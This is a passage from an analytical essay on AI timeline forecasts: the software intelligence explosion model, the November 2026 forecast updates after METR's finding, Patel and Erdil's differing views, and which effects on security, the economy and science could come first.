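Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles, and p reflects how much researchers get in each other's way. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. Their middle value for r is 1.2, but they consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 possible. In their model, r falls as software gets closer to the best it could be.

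Before full automation, software doubles every three months. In the middle case, full automation at first makes progress about eight times as fast, so the next doubling takes 11 days. With middle values for everything else, three years' worth of progress takes roughly ten months, and progress is already slowing by the end.

Davidson and Houlden count better data as part of better software rather than modeling it separately, and assume that the past relationship between effort and results continues. Data also affects their estimate of how far software could improve. They think AI could eventually learn far more efficiently than a human brain. Their most generous estimates, which they scale down in total in case they have counted some gains twice, include a gain of about 300,000-fold from better learning algorithms and coordination, and about 300 million-fold from giving AI more, better and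 more relevant data than a person gets. If such data were hard to get, software would reach its limits sooner.

In his 2026 essay, Davidson added two reasons to expect data to slow an explosion. Companies now improve their data by paying experts, but an AI that is better than the experts will have to write its own examples. Current models also learn techniques from millions of tutorials and forum posts, and there will be none about a technique that AI has just invented. He would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

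Davidson and Houlden give a 60 percent chance that three years of progress would fit into one year, and a 40 percent chance that it would fit into four months. If scarce data made everything take three times as long, those four months would become a year, so the chance of three years' progress in one year would fall to about 40 percent. A twofold delay would leave it between 40 and 60 percent. The forecast is therefore fairly robust to data problems that slow every step by the same proportion. It would be much less robust if each new generation of techniques needed examples that were harder to produce than the last, and Davidson gives no measurement that rules this out.

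Algorithms that work well only in large training runs could be a bigger obstacle to a software intelligence explosion. Davidson wrote in September that they might halve r, from a middle value of 1.2 to 0.6, which could prevent an explosion. By late November he expected only a small effect. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so training runs have little time to grow between measurements and inflate the results. He is guessing about the companies' private practices, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

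The 60 percent estimate also applies only if a company fully automates AI research. If there is a 50 percent chance of that happening by 2030, the chance of an explosion of this size by then is at most about 30 percent.

### What changed forecasters' minds in November

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes regular updates on when it expects AI to reach certain milestones. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their dates had barely changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

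Less than three months later, the forecasts had changed a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before influenced the forecasters more than anything else. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November.

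A surprise that big could mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose somebody gave the speed-up a 4 percent chance beforehand, and an assessment like METR's would report it 80 percent of the time if it was real and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. After a positive report, that person should put the chance that it's real at about 25 percent. If the false-alarm rate were 2 percent instead of 10, the figure would be just over 60 percent. Lifland and colleagues had good reasons not to take their model so literally, but the example shows how much their new dates depend on trusting one assessment whose most informative evidence outsiders can't see.

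They also extrapolated several trends, including how much more productive researchers say AI makes them and how much of Anthropic's research AI can do by itself. The resulting dates ranged from early 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these trends use Anthropic's figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with independent data. All of the trends concern AI's effect on software research, and none includes a separate estimate of how much data AI will need for other jobs.

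Patel used to be one of the best-known sceptics about data. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he was puzzled that people expected human-like AI soon while AI companies were paying suppliers to teach models web browsing and spreadsheets one skill at a time. He reasoned that this would be a waste of money if models were about to learn on the job as people do. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

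He also cites METR's assessment and reports from AI companies. For example, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of AI a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. This shows how useful they think AI is, but not how much more they discovered. Mathematics seems to have impressed him most. Models could barely do school competition problems in 2024, but by the autumn of 2026 they had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

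The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI still shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company is satisfied if a new training method works. Patel adds that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

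This is a good argument about cheap experiments. It is weaker for frontier-scale experiments, because a company can't try a thousand combinations when each one costs as much as a new model. It also has very little bearing on physical work.

Patel still largely holds his earlier view of the data problem, and he still says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he now accepts the first half of Davidson's argument, that AI can get good enough at research to invent a much better learner, and he expects that learner to solve the remaining problems.

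### Whether 2027 and 2040 are so far apart

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil's main reason is that a software intelligence explosion would require enormous gains from a fixed amount of computing and a roughly fixed amount of real data. He doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect that, and puts the chance of it happening in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo, on the same programme, thinks it more likely than not, and expects AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research speeds up.

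Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 are forecasts for different milestones, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The AI Futures Project expects AI research to be automated in 2027, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that white-collar work will be automated before 2028. Erdil's date is for full automation, which sounds like a much higher standard, since most people would take it to include plumbing and nursing. Erdil and Kokotajlo both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20 percent and Kokotajlo said more than 50. They agreed that this is not a huge difference, and that either figure is high enough for governments to need a plan.

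Erdil is also the only one of these forecasters to make a prediction about physical work that will be easy to check soon. He expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. He also expects it to be able to beat any game on Steam, the large online games shop. How much practice it needs to beat an unfamiliar game would be useful evidence about sample efficiency.

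The forecasters aren't independent of one another. Patel wrote his essay with help from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden used interviews and estimates from *AI 2027* to decide how much full automation would speed up research, and in November the AI Futures Project used a model of Davidson's as one of its methods. Both Patel and the AI Futures Project moved their dates within weeks of reading METR's assessment. If Anthropic's speed-up turned out to be 1.3-fold, which METR wouldn't find surprising, several forecasts would probably move back together. This is partly why Erdil's disagreement is useful, though he too is relying on judgement and has no better measurement.

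### Which effects would come first

AI's effects would arrive at different times even if everyone agreed on when it will match the best experts. The table gives rough estimates of how long one test of an idea takes in different kinds of work, and lists what remains to be done once the idea works.

| Kind of work | How to tell whether an idea works | Time for one test | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|---|
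| Software | Run the program | Seconds to hours | Persuade people to use it |
| Cyber operations | Try the attack on a copy of the target | Minutes to days | Little for an attacker, but defenders must repair every machine at risk |
| Office work | Ask an expert, or see how the customer reacts | Hours to years | Reorganise the firm and get access to its records |
| Materials | Make a sample and measure it | Days, or years to test how well it lasts | Build a plant that can make it cheaply |
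| Manufacturing | Run the production line | Weeks to months | Build machines and factories |
| Medicine | Treat patients and follow them | Months to decades | Win approval and produce the drug |

Transformative changes in security, the economy and science could come years apart, and security might change first. An AI that finds serious weaknesses in widely used software can test its attacks without waiting for anything physical, and its owner doesn't need to persuade a regulator or retrain staff. Defenders could use the same AI to write fixes just as quickly, but a hospital may still have to shut down old equipment to install them. The dangerous effects could therefore come before many of the useful ones.

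Ramani and Wang's example of writing and building gives a rough guide to the effects on the economy. If office work were half of the economy and AI did all of it at no cost, output could at most double. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of about 7 percent a year, more than twice the 3 percent they treat as the historical limit. Many people would reasonably call such a decade transformative. But growth would then fall back, instead of continuing as in a lasting industrial revolution, unless robots or better-organised factories had started to speed up physical work as well.

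Progress in science would be similarly uneven. Mathematics has already changed a great deal, and fields that need only simulations could follow, but biology and materials science would still need laboratories. Transformer points out that AI might need 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing, unless somebody finds a reliable proxy.

If the AI Futures Project is right and AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, it could design an excellent new drug in 2028. Trials usually take about seven years, so the drug would reach ordinary patients in about 2035. If such an AI arrived only in 2040, the same drug would reach them in about 2048. So someone who cares mainly about new medicines could accept the most aggressive of these forecasts and still not expect a transformation before the mid-2030s.
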